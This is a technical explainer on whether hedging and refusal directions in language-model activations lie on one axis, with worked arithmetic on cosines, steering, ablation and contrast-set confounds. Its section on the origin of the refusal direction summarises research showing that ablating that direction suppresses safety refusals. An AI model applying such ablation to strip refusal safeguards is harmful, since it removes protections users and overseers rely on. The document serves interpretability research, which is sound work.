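# Do two concept directions in a language model lie on the same axis? Comparing hedging and refusal

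## Residual streams, concept directions and what "the same axis" can mean

A concept direction is a vector in a neural network's internal activation space that researchers use to track or control one concept or behaviour. Researchers have published directions in large language models for sentiment, truthfulness, sycophancy, refusal and many other concepts. If the direction for refusing a request and the direction for hedging an answer point the same way, perhaps the model handles both through one internal variable, something like general caution. Perhaps refusing and hedging are two ends of one scale if their directions are opposite. Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is easy to compute but harder to interpret, partly because "the same axis" can mean several things.

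### Where the directions live

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. Most current models are transformers, which carry one long list of numbers, called the residual stream, through the layers at every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it through a linear map, computes something and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream therefore equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

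The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A list of two numbers can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. In the same way, a list of 4,096 numbers is a point, called the activation, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where lengths and angles follow the same formulas. One prompt produces an activation for each layer and token, so finding a direction always involves choosing which activations to use. The individual entries have no special status because, as Elhage and colleagues note, rotating the whole space along with every matrix that touches it would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

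The idea that concepts correspond to directions in this space is called the linear representation hypothesis. It has roots in word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one gender vector separated both pairs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that networks represent all their features as linear directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version looks false, since some models represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that it doesn't cover a given counterexample, so the survey recommends stating the claim for one model, layer, concept and dataset at a time. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*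 (2024) offers some theoretical support by proving, within a simplified mathematical model of language, that next-token training and gradient descent together favour linear representations. But Lee and colleagues observe that proofs of this kind cover only a model's last layer, while experiments find linear structure most clearly in the middle layers. For hedging and refusal, linearity is therefore a working assumption that has to be checked separately.

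### The arithmetic in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions. A researcher runs the model on two requests that it refuses and records the activations (5, 4) and (3, 6). Two requests that it answers give (0, 1) and (2, 1). The two sets form the contrast, and the difference-in-means direction is the mean of the positive set minus the mean of the negative set:

r = mean(positive) − mean(negative) = (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4)

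The length of r, written ‖r‖, is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and points in the same direction as r.

Now suppose that the same procedure, with hedged and unhedged answers, gave h = (2, 0). The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The cosine then divides by both lengths, so that only the angle counts:

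r · h = 3×2 + 4×0 = 6

cos(r, h) = (r · h) / (‖r‖ × ‖h‖) = 6 / (5 × 2) = 0.6

A cosine of +1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite direction and 0 a right angle; 0.6 corresponds to about 53 degrees. (All this takes the ordinary dot product for granted as the measure of angles, an assumption that the linear representation hypothesis does not itself supply, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out.)

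Projection gives the position of a single activation along a direction. For the activation x = (2, 6):

x · u = 2×0.6 + 6×0.8 = 6

That value is measured from the zero point of the space. The same activation scores 2.1 when measured from the midpoint between the two means, (2.5, 3). Both numbers are correct, and a different origin could make the score negative, so a projection needs a stated origin before interpreting its sign.

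The remaining two formulas change the activation while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction. Ablation subtracts whatever component the activation already has along it:

steering: x + a×r = (2, 6) + 1×(3, 4) = (5, 10)

ablation: x − (x · u)×u = (2, 6) − 6×(0.6, 0.8) = (−1.6, 1.2)

Steering raised the projection from 6 to 11, and ablation brought it to exactly 0. If the researcher had used −r instead, steering would have moved the activation in the opposite direction, but ablation would have given the same result. Ablation depends only on the line the vector lies along, while steering also depends on the vector's sign and length.

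The example also shows that, with an intermediate cosine, intervening on r changes the projection on the hedging direction h. That projection was initially 2 for x. Adding r raised it to 5, and ablating r lowered it to −1.6. Because the cosine is 0.6, each unit step along r moves the activation 0.6 units along h.

### Hedging, safety refusal and epistemic abstention

Hedging means giving an answer while expressing doubt about it. If asked when a bridge opened, a model that hedges might write, "Probably 1932, though I'm not certain of the year."

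Safety refusal means declining a request because it is harmful or against policy. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Llama-3 70B was asked for a defamatory article and replied, "I cannot create content that defames a U.S. president or any individual."

In epistemic abstention, a model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge or because the question has no definite answer. For example, a model asked how many people lived in a particular hamlet in 1340 might write, "No record I know of gives that figure, so I can't say."

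Abstention is hard to separate from refusal and hedging because it is worded like refusal ("I can't") and, like hedging, arises from doubt. If the examples of either behaviour include abstentions, a hedging direction and a refusal direction may overlap for that reason alone.

### The origin of the refusal direction

Most comparisons of this kind go back to the paper by Arditi and colleagues. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They computed a difference-in-means vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions for every layer and each template token that follows the user's instruction. For each model, they kept the vector that worked best on separate validation prompts. Removing it had to suppress refusal and adding it had to induce refusal, with as little other change as possible.

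*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a forum post that previewed the paper, predicted that erasing the direction should block refusal and that injecting it should cause refusal. To test the first prediction, the researchers ablated the direction throughout the model and ran 100 harmful instructions. Models that had refused nearly all of them refused far fewer. To test the second, they added the direction at one layer and ran 100 harmless instructions, and the models started refusing those. For example, when asked about the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous.

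The researchers also ran standard capability tests to check whether ablation had reduced refusals simply by breaking the models. For the largest model in each family, scores on two knowledge and reasoning tests and one mathematics test changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. These drops are small, but the direction may encode something besides refusal.

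The idea had precursors. The post credits earlier researchers with extracting a refusal direction from multiple-choice pairs, though steering with it did not get past refusals in open-ended text. It is also frank about the label. The contrast separated harmful from harmless prompts, and the team made no claim about what the resulting directions represent: "harm" or "danger" would fit too. Anyone who finds that hedging aligns with this vector has to ask which of those it aligns with. (Nor is the direction unique. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several that mediate refusal.)

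### Three claims inside one phrase

The claim that hedging and refusal lie on the same axis can be about geometry, ranking or cause. Lee and colleagues describe a similar split from earlier work on single concepts: whether example pairs differ within a shared subspace, whether a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector changes it.

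The geometric claim is that the two vectors lie on one line, with a cosine near +1 or −1. It is the only one of the three claims that a cosine measures directly. It isn't obvious how near is near enough, since even at a cosine of 0.95, the part of one vector perpendicular to the other has 31% of that vector's length. Exact alignment would establish the other two claims at the layer and token where it holds, because the two directions would rank every input alike (or in exactly reverse order), and steering with one would equal steering with a rescaled copy of the other. But two directions can rank inputs alike or have the same steering effect without being aligned.

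A researcher can compare two directions by projecting the activations for a set of prompts onto each, sorting the prompts by score and comparing the two orders. Whether the orders agree depends on the inputs as well as the directions. For example, the activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) have the same order along (1, 0) and (0, 1), although the cosine between those directions is 0.

Two directions can both work as classifiers without lying on the same axis. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell rhetorical questions from information-seeking ones on two social-media datasets. Probes from one dataset still worked on the other, with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8 (the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one). But the cosines between the two datasets' probes were typically only 0.2 to 0.4,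 and the top fifths of their rankings often overlapped by less than 0.2, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. At one layer of one model, the direction from the Reddit data ranked long argumentative passages highest, while the direction from the Twitter data ranked short quips highest. A refusal probe that also detects hedging therefore shows that the two concepts share some signal, but falls well short of showing that they share an axis.

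The causal claim is that intervening on one direction is interchangeable with intervening on the other. Probing cannot establish this, because an activation can contain information that the model's output doesn't depend on. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted 11 directions from different kinds of refusal and non-compliance, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. Steering the model Gemma-2-9B along any of them raised its refusal rate on harmful prompts to 92% or more, so the directions looked interchangeable under steering. They differed under ablation. Removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities.

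The steering half of that result is somewhat suspect because, at the strength in question, Gemma also refused at least 93% of the benign prompts. When steering makes a model refuse almost everything, there is little room for the effects of different directions to differ. Joad and colleagues do report a broadly similar trade-off at lower strengths, which eases this concern somewhat. Still, a claim that directions are interchangeable should specify the intervention and its strength.

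### Four possible relations

The table lists the possible relations between two directions and what we would expect to see for hedging and refusal under each. The null baseline is the range of cosines we would expect if the two behaviours shared nothing of interest.

| Relation | Cosine | Ranking of prompts | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign | Near +1 | Prompts that score high on refusal also score high on hedging | A mild push towards refusal makes answers more hedged; ablating either direction affects both behaviours |
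| Opposite sign | Near −1 | The two orders reverse | A push towards refusal makes the remaining answers blunter; a push towards hedging makes refusals rarer; ablating either direction affects both behaviours |
| Partly shared | Outside the null baseline, well short of ±1 | Loose agreement (or loose reversal) that varies with the prompts | Steering one behaviour shifts the other somewhat; ablating one direction leaves part of the other behaviour intact |
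| Unrelated | Within the null baseline | No agreement, unless the chosen prompts happen to tie the two together | Steering one behaviour leaves the other roughly alone |

Each row has a plausible explanation. Hedging and refusal might share a sign because both hold back commitment. They might have opposite signs because hedging lets a model answer a question it would otherwise refuse. Opposite signs would still put them on one axis. The sign also depends on how the researcher labels the answers, since swapping the hedged and plain ones changes a cosine of −0.9 to +0.9.

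We would expect two directions to overlap partially if the behaviours share some mechanisms but also have some of their own. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) examines how much of the direction for each of two types of refusal is shared and how much is specific to that type. Partial overlap can also be negative. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports cosines of −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model between a persona direction and the refusal direction, while random controls stayed below 0.05 in absolute value. The paper's interpretation that the persona vector has a component opposing refusal seems fair, but a cosine of −0.28 corresponds to an angle of about 106 degrees, which is much closer to a right angle than to the 180 degrees between opposite directions.

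The last row is less reliable than it looks, because a cosine of 0 guarantees only that a push along one direction leaves the projection on the other unchanged at the point of intervention. Later layers are nonlinear and can mix the two again, and Wollschläger and colleagues show that orthogonal directions need not be independent under intervention.

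## Choosing the prompts and responses to contrast

A difference-in-means direction contains every average difference between its two sets of examples, not only the one the researcher named it after. Two directions can therefore have a high cosine similarity because both contrasts include the same difference in topic or answer style, even when the behaviours have little in common.

### Prompt-defined and behaviour-defined contrasts

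Arditi and colleagues derived their refusal direction from a prompt-defined contrast between harmful and harmless instructions, which a researcher could sort before running any model. For a behaviour-defined contrast, the researcher runs the model first and sorts the examples by its responses, such as requests it refused and requests it answered. Ordinary chat models refuse almost all of the harmful instructions and answer almost all of the harmless ones, so both methods sort the examples in nearly the same way. The resulting vector could therefore track harmfulness, refusal or both.

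Suppose that harmfulness shifts the mean activation by a vector m and that refusal shifts it by a vector f. Relative to harmless requests that the model answers, the four possible groups have these means:

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | m + f | m |
| Harmless | f | 0 |

The usual contrast subtracts the bottom right cell from the top left one and gives m + f. Subtracting within a row leaves only f, and subtracting within a column leaves only m. Real effects may not be exactly additive, but separating them still requires some harmful requests that the model answers or some harmless requests that it refuses.

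Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused, for three chat models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters). They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the template text that follows it. At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by harmfulness, and harmful requests that the model answered were mostly close to the other harmful requests. At the end of the template, the activations grouped by whether the model refused. The harmful requests it answered were close to the harmless ones it answered, and the harmless requests it refused were close to the harmful ones it refused.

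The team then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama 2, their average cosine similarity was about 0.1. At the best layer in Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. To distinguish their effects, the researchers appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

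This is good evidence that the two directions do different things. The cosine of 0.1 is weaker evidence, because the two directions also came from different tokens. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) has the same limitation. It took its harm direction from matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests and found a cosine of 0.16 with a refusal direction from a later token. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), which studied refusal across languages in one multilingual model, compared the harm direction with the change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal. The cosine never exceeded 0.10 in absolute value at any layer.

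*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* also uses a cleaner contrast. Its moral judgment direction separates approving from disapproving judgments on items with the same correct label, so it can't simply track that label. The researchers extracted it at the same token as the refusal direction, which rules out token position as an explanation for a low cosine between the two.

A hedging direction could align with a harmful-minus-harmless vector simply because the hedging examples involve touchier subjects.

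### Topic, tone and other passengers

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured how much an unwanted topic can skew a concept direction in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering, and grouped the instructions into five topics. One training set kept the natural mix of topics, while another of the same size drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. The direction from the skewed set (the mean for the concept minus the average of all the class means) had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. Skewing the set lowered the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306, and subtracting the topic component raised it to 0.583.

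Suppose that two concept directions each have a cosine of 0.849 with the same topic direction and nothing else in common. Their cosine with each other is 0.849 × 0.849, or about 0.72. This could be mistaken for a strong relationship between the concepts, although the topic accounts for all of it. A skew of 90% is extreme for a carefully built dataset, but one that contrasts requests about weapons and drugs with everyday requests for recipes and emails may come close.

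Tone and format can enter a direction in the same way. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a sample pair for formality that contrasts a professional email about quarterly performance with a text to a friend about the quarter. The two prompts also differ in medium and audience, and probably in the length of the reply they call for. A direction computed from such pairs could work well for steering but still be a poor choice for a cosine comparison.

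Sorting by behaviour doesn't remove the problem, because behaviour is rarely spread evenly over the prompts. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) points out that in classification tasks, if a model's failures fall mostly in one class, the successes-minus-failures vector largely captures the difference between the classes. Similarly, if a model hedges on dates and answers plainly about capital cities, the "hedging" direction will partly be a dates-minus-capitals direction. One remedy the paper lists is to balance both sets by class, so that the class difference cancels.

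### What counts as hedging

Researchers also need a rule for deciding which answers are hedged, and the published rules differ most in how they treat abstentions.

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines the decisiveness of a claim as the probability a reader would give it based only on the wording of the response. "It opened in 1932" is more decisive than "I think it opened in 1932", whether or not the date is correct. The paper leaves out abstentions because they contain no claim to score. The models abstained on 1% of questions under a standard prompt and on 10% when told to hedge where uncertain, so the exclusion matters more when the prompt invites doubt.

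Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected human confidence scores from 0 to 100 for thousands of hedged expressions and told annotators to give 0 to any response that declined to answer. When they evaluated models, they counted abstentions as zero confidence in one measure and excluded them from another. They also describe an older scheme that labels responses "don't know", "uncertain" or "confident". They consider it too coarse, which is fair for grading hedges, but it is useful for building a contrast because it separates abstention from hedging.

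Language-model judges apply these definitions noisily. Tao and colleagues tested the decisiveness prompt from Yona and colleagues against the human scores and found mean squared errors between 278 and 385, depending on the judge, or typical errors of 17 to 20 points out of 100. When a researcher keeps only the most and least hedged answers, errors of this size matter less than a systematic rule for scoring abstentions, because the rule determines which answers end up at the extremes.

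Hedging can also have nothing to do with doubt. In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Parent and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether people of 205 national and ethnic identities should have particular human rights. They counted a response as hedged if it referred to an opposing point of view, even one that it played down or only implied. Raising the opposing view just to refute it didn't count, and neither did factual background on a country's laws. A response can hedge in this sense without expressing doubt about any fact. The answer "probably 1932" expresses doubt but wouldn't count as hedged, because it doesn't refer to an opposing view.

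A direction for neutrality and a direction for doubt could therefore differ a lot, even though both would be called hedging. The neutrality direction might overlap more with refusal, since models also tend to refuse prompts about contested political subjects. The shared subject matter could then explain the overlap.

### The verbal uncertainty feature

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to find a direction for expressed doubt. It defines an answer's verbal uncertainty as 1 minus the probability that a listener would give to the answer's claim after hearing it. Yona and colleagues call that probability decisiveness.

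To measure verbal uncertainty, the researchers asked a model each question and told it to answer in one sentence and hedge if uncertain. They sampled several answers per question, and Llama 3.1 70B scored each answer's decisiveness from 0 to 1. A question's verbal uncertainty was 1 minus the score, averaged over its answers. The researchers then took the questions with the highest and lowest uncertainty and recorded the activations at the last token of each question. At every layer, they computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations and scaled it to length 1.

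They did this for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on three sets of factual questions: TriviaQA, written by trivia enthusiasts; NQ-Open, focused on material in Wikipedia; and PopQA, generated from a database of facts about named entities. In all three models, the directions from different question sets had high cosine similarity from the middle layers onwards. The directions also changed little when other language models did the scoring.

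Adding the direction made answers more uncertain, and subtracting it made them more assertive. Stronger steering had larger effects. The direction from TriviaQA also worked on the other two datasets. Steering affected Qwen2.5 much less than the other models. Ji and colleagues attribute this to Qwen2.5's larger activations, because adding a vector of length 1 changes them proportionally less.

They then compared verbal uncertainty with semantic uncertainty, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing and computed the entropy of the groups. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and ln 10, or about 2.3, if all ten differ. Before any steering, the models' wording did not reliably indicate how much their answers varied in meaning. The correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty ranged from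 0.05 (Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA) to 0.71 (Llama 3.1 70B, added for this part of the study, on TriviaQA).

Abstentions explain some of that gap. If a model replies "I don't know" ten times, all ten answers mean the same thing, so its semantic uncertainty is 0 while its verbal uncertainty is at the maximum. The two lowest correlations, 0.05 and 0.08, come from the two cases in which models abstained most, on 43% and 37% of questions.

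Giving abstentions the maximum uncertainty score is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a hedging direction. The judge's instructions set decisiveness to 0, and therefore uncertainty to 1, whenever an answer avoids the question. Among the worked examples in the prompt, only an abstention has an uncertainty above 0.5. An answer that begins "I'm not really sure about this" but then names an episode of a television series has a decisiveness of 0.6, so its uncertainty is only 0.4. For their steering experiments on hallucination, Ji and colleagues built the uncertain set from questions scoring at least 0.9. That set probably consists largely of abstentions, and the resulting direction mixes hedging with abstention in proportions that nobody has measured.

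One of their case studies shows the mixture. When asked which river besides the Hudson and the East bounds Manhattan, the model answered the Harlem River without steering. At steering strengths of 0.14 and 0.70, its answer expressed uncertainty but still named the Harlem. At 1.4, it responded that it could not verify the name. Steering that targeted likely hallucinations cut confident wrong answers by about 30% on average, but it also increased abstentions, which rose from 15% to 44% of questions for Mistral on PopQA.

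Ji and colleagues also checked the direction without a judge, by comparing each answer with a list of stock phrases. But the list ranges from "This is just an educated guess" to "I simply don't know", so it also mixes hedging with declining to answer.

The two sets also contain different questions. The activations come from the end of the question, before the model has written anything, so the direction may partly track obscure subjects or unfamiliar names. Agreement across three sets of factual questions doesn't rule this out, since all three contain easy and obscure items. Steering doesn't rule it out either, because steering towards unfamiliarity could also make a model hedge.

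The paper and its appendices contain no comparison with a safety refusal direction. The "refusal rate" they report is the share of questions the model declines to answer because it doesn't know the answer. The paper cites Arditi and colleagues as a precedent for its method. It supports the claim that a model's expressed uncertainty can be steered along a line, but it doesn't test whether that line is also the refusal axis.

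### How a shared set of answers can decide the sign

Even with clean sets of hedged and refused answers, the choice of what to subtract from them can produce a sizeable cosine of either sign. Let R, H and D be the mean activations for refused, hedged and direct answers, and suppose that the three means are equally far apart. The simplest example gives each mean its own coordinate:

R = (1, 0, 0), H = (0, 1, 0), D = (0, 0, 1)

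A researcher who uses direct answers as the negative set for both behaviours gets

R − D = (1, 0, −1)

H − D = (0, 1, −1)

cos(R − D, H − D) = 1 / (√2 × √2) = +0.5

A colleague with the same data might want to know what distinguishes a hedged answer from an outright refusal, and use refusals as the negative set for hedging:

H − R = (−1, 1, 0)

cos(R − D, H − R) = −1 / (√2 × √2) = −0.5

The same three means have produced a positive relationship and a negative one. In the first comparison, both vectors contain −D. In the second, one vector contains R and the other −R. The result doesn't depend on these coordinates. For any three means at an equal distance s from each other,

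(R − D) · (H − D) = ½(‖R − D‖² + ‖H − D‖² − ‖R − H‖²) = ½s²

and dividing by s² gives 0.5. Geometrically, the means form an equilateral triangle with angles of 60 degrees, and reversing one side turns 60 degrees into 120.

The negative examples can legitimately be either opposite to the concept or independent of it. *EasySteer* (2025), which describes a software framework for steering, allows both. The choice has to be the same for hedging and refusal, and reported alongside the cosine.

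More data won't shrink this effect, because it comes from the true means. Small samples add a second effect. Suppose that the true R − D and H − D are at right angles, each with a squared length of 100, and that activations have 4,096 coordinates, each with a variance of 1. With 128 examples per set, the error in each estimated mean has an expected squared length of 4,096 / 128 = 32. The error in D enters both differences, so it adds 32 to their dot product. Each difference contains the errors of two means, which brings its squared length to 100 + 32 + 32 = 164. The estimated cosine is about 32 / 164, or 0.2, although the true cosine is 0.

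The same problem occurs in other fields. In single-cell biology, *Diversity by Design* (2025) examines gene-expression changes that researchers measure by subtracting the same control mean from every treatment. Bias in that control makes all the changes look similar, so predicting the average change scores well. *Shared Control Individuals in Health Policy Evaluations* (2023) deals with the sampling error. Some of the same people served as controls in several of its 12 analyses of medical cannabis laws, and accounting for the resulting correlation widened the confidence intervals.

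*Fisher-Rao Distance Detects Shifts in Kinematic Profiles under Cognitive Load* (2026), a study of movement, deals with a counterpart of the negative case. Correlating a baseline with the change from that baseline puts the baseline on both sides, once with a minus sign, which pushes the correlation below 0. To measure how far, the researchers pooled each participant's measurements, split them at random and recomputed the correlation. A similar check can be used here. If a researcher shuffles the labels R, H and D among all the responses and keeps the sets equal in size, the cosine of R − D with H − D should be around +0.5, and that of R − D with H − R around −0.5. A reported cosine of 0.5 between directions that share a control may therefore be no higher than random labels would produce.

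Giving each behaviour its own control fixes this. Let D₁ be direct answers to requests like the refused ones, and D₂ direct answers to questions like the hedged ones. If all four means are equally far apart, each can again have its own coordinate, and R − D₁ and H − D₂ have a cosine of exactly 0. Splitting one pool of direct answers into two random halves removes only the spurious 0.2 in the example above, because the halves have separate sampling errors. The +0.5 stays because the halves have the same true mean.

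Separate controls don't remove what all direct answers have in common. If D₁ and D₂ are both confident, complete and helpful, both directions will point away from those qualities. The directions would then arguably share an axis of not answering plainly, which might have little to do with caution.

A researcher who has hedged, refused and direct answers to the same prompts can use each set in turn as the shared baseline and measure the cosine between the directions to the other two. The three means form a triangle, which has at most one angle of 90 degrees or more, so at least two of the three cosines will always be positive, and a single positive value means little. If the means lie on one line, the cosine is near −1 when the middle set is the baseline and near +1 for the other two baselines. Hedging in the middle would fit a scale running from direct answers to refusals, while direct answers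 in the middle would put hedging and refusal at opposite ends of the axis.

### A workable design

A comparison of hedging with safety refusal needs four sets:

| Set | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Requests close to the model's refusal boundary, on a fixed list of topics | Declines on grounds of harm or policy |
| Refusal control | Requests matched for topic and harmfulness | Complies |
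| Hedged | Answerable factual questions on the same list of topics | Gives a specific answer and marks doubt about it |
| Hedging control | The same questions | Gives the same answer without the doubt |

Matching the refused and answered requests for harmfulness keeps the contrast within one row of the earlier two-by-two table. The match will never be perfect, because the harmful requests that a model answers are likely to be milder than those it refuses. It helps to build a second contrast from harmless requests, some of which the model wrongly refuses, and check whether the two refusal directions are similar.

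The hedged set needs to exclude abstentions, and a simple rule is to require an answer that someone could mark right or wrong. This rule would include the steered reply that named the Harlem River while expressing doubt, but not the reply that gave no name because it could not be verified. Abstentions can form a fifth set with its own control, so that the researcher can directly measure their overlap with hedging and refusal.

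Using the same questions for the hedged answers and their controls removes topic and difficulty from that contrast, but it works only if the activations come from the response. Before the response begins, identical prompts produce identical activations. A researcher who reads activations at the end of the prompt has to use different questions, matched as closely as possible for subject and obscurity. (Asking for doubt in the prompt would separate the activations too, but the direction might then track the instruction to hedge.)

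Length and format need checking because hedges add words and refusals are often short. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the common differences between contrast sets and filters its examples automatically. Its contrasts are lists of clue words, and it drops any pair whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens. It also removes near-duplicates and pairs that give the answer away. Only about a quarter of the candidates survive, so a study should start with several times the number of pairs it needs. If the examples are full sentences, neutral detail can make the control answer about as long as the hedged one. For example, "It opened in 1932 and still carries traffic today" is about as long as "It probably opened in 1932, but I'm not certain."

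The refusal "I can't help with that" and the hedge "I'm not certain, but" both start in the first person. If the control answers never do, both directions will include a first-person component, which will raise their cosine similarity.

If a possible confound remains after matching, the researcher can compute a direction for it. For length, the researcher subtracts the mean activation for short direct answers from the mean for long direct answers and scales the result to length 1. If the refusal direction has a cosine of a with this length direction and the hedging direction has a cosine of b, then length contributes a × b to the cosine between refusal and hedging. For example, if a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, length contributes 0.3.

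## Extracting each direction: method, layer and token

Even with well-matched examples, a researcher still has to choose which layer and token to take activations from, and how to turn them into a single vector. The method alone can determine whether several concepts seem to share an axis. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two methods on the same data, for six aspects of what it calls functional metacognition. The difference-in-means vectors lay mostly along one line, but the weight vectors of trained probes were nearly at right angles to each other. In Qwen3-235B, no two probe vectors had a cosine above 0.15 in absolute value.

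### What each method optimises

| Method | What it optimises | What sets the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | Nothing explicitly; it is the step from one mean to the other | The labels |
| Linear discriminant | The gap between the two means, relative to the spread within each set | The labels |
| Logistic regression | The probability that the classifier gives to the correct labels | The labels |
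| First principal component | The variance along the direction | Nothing |
| Gradient descent on outputs | The match between the steered model's output and a target | The target |
| Sparse-autoencoder decoder vector | The reconstruction of activations from a few vectors | The rule that features have non-negative strengths |

If ablating a single direction leaves every linear classifier unable to tell two classes apart, that direction must be the difference in means. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how Llama 2 models represent true and false statements, derives this from an earlier theorem.

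The linear discriminant corrects the difference in means for the way the activations vary within each set:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the two means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies within the sets and how each pair of coordinates varies together. If the spread is equal in every direction, the correction doesn't change the direction. *The Geometry of Truth* also proves that logistic regression gives the same direction as the linear discriminant when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and the data are unlimited.

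In practice, with 128 examples per set and 4,096 coordinates, Σ has no inverse, and infinitely many directions separate the two sets perfectly. The training settings, especially the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), then determine which direction the researcher gets. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) leaves a logistic probe out of its main evaluation because the probe's direction depends on these settings. The paper instead finds its truth direction by regressing the activations on two labels at once: whether a statement is true and whether it is negated. The same approach would suit hedging, with length or topic as the second label.

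Probe weights can also be in the wrong units. Researchers often standardise activations before training a probe, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) explains that dividing each weight by that standard deviation converts the probe back to the original coordinates. For example, if the standard deviations are 1 and 10, the weights (1, 1) become (1, 0.1). The cosine between these two versions of the same probe is only 0.77.

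Principal component analysis needs more care because it doesn't use the labels. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a common recipe: subtracting the activations within each positive–negative pair, centring the differences on their mean and taking the first component. If every pair is subtracted in the same order, centring removes the difference-in-means vector, and the component describes only how the differences vary around it. Shuffling the order within pairs avoids this because the differences then average roughly zero, but it loses the direction's sign.

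The first principal component may not capture the behaviour, because the behaviour may not be what varies most. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), which examines whether models encode how recently they were trained on something, a linear probe could separate older from newer training data. But the two groups overlapped completely on the first two principal components, which together covered less than 13% of the variance. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), the first two components for sycophancy could have similar variance, so either might capture the behaviour. To compare two models, the researchers tried all four pairings of components and kept the highest signed correlation. This is a reasonable way to find a match, but it would be useless for deciding a sign, because if four independent correlations are each equally likely to be positive or negative, the highest is positive 15 times out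 of 16.

A component's arbitrary sign is easy to fix by projecting labelled examples onto it and flipping it if the negative examples score higher on average. Without this step, a cosine of −0.8 between a hedging component and a refusal component means the same as +0.8. Reporting the absolute value is valid, but it doesn't show whether the behaviours have the same or opposite signs.

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, the decoder vectors. Because their coefficients in the sum are never negative, each vector has a definite sign. Training uses no labels, so the researcher has to choose the "hedging" vector afterwards, usually by looking at which texts activate it. One concept may also be split across several vectors. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that found separate features for harmfulness and refusal,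 but the harmfulness features often corresponded to particular dangerous words in the prompt.

### One dataset with two directions

Suppose that the first coordinate of a two-dimensional residual stream rises when a model hedges and also when a question is technical. The second rises only when a question is technical. A researcher records four plain and four hedged answers:

plain: (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1), (−1, 1), with mean (0, 0)

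hedged: (7, 3), (1, −3), (5, −1), (3, 1), with mean (4, 0)

The difference in means is d = (4, 0). Within each set, both coordinates have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, so the linear discriminant is:

Σ = [5 4; 4 5], Σ⁻¹ = (1/9) × [5 −4; −4 5]

w = Σ⁻¹d = (20/9, −16/9), which points the same way as (5, −4)

cos(d, w) = 5 / √41 = 0.78

The two directions are about 39 degrees apart, although they come from the same eight points and labels. The discriminant has a large negative weight on the second coordinate, where the sets have the same mean. That coordinate carries no information about hedging on its own, but it indicates how much of the first coordinate comes from technicality, so subtracting it cancels that part.

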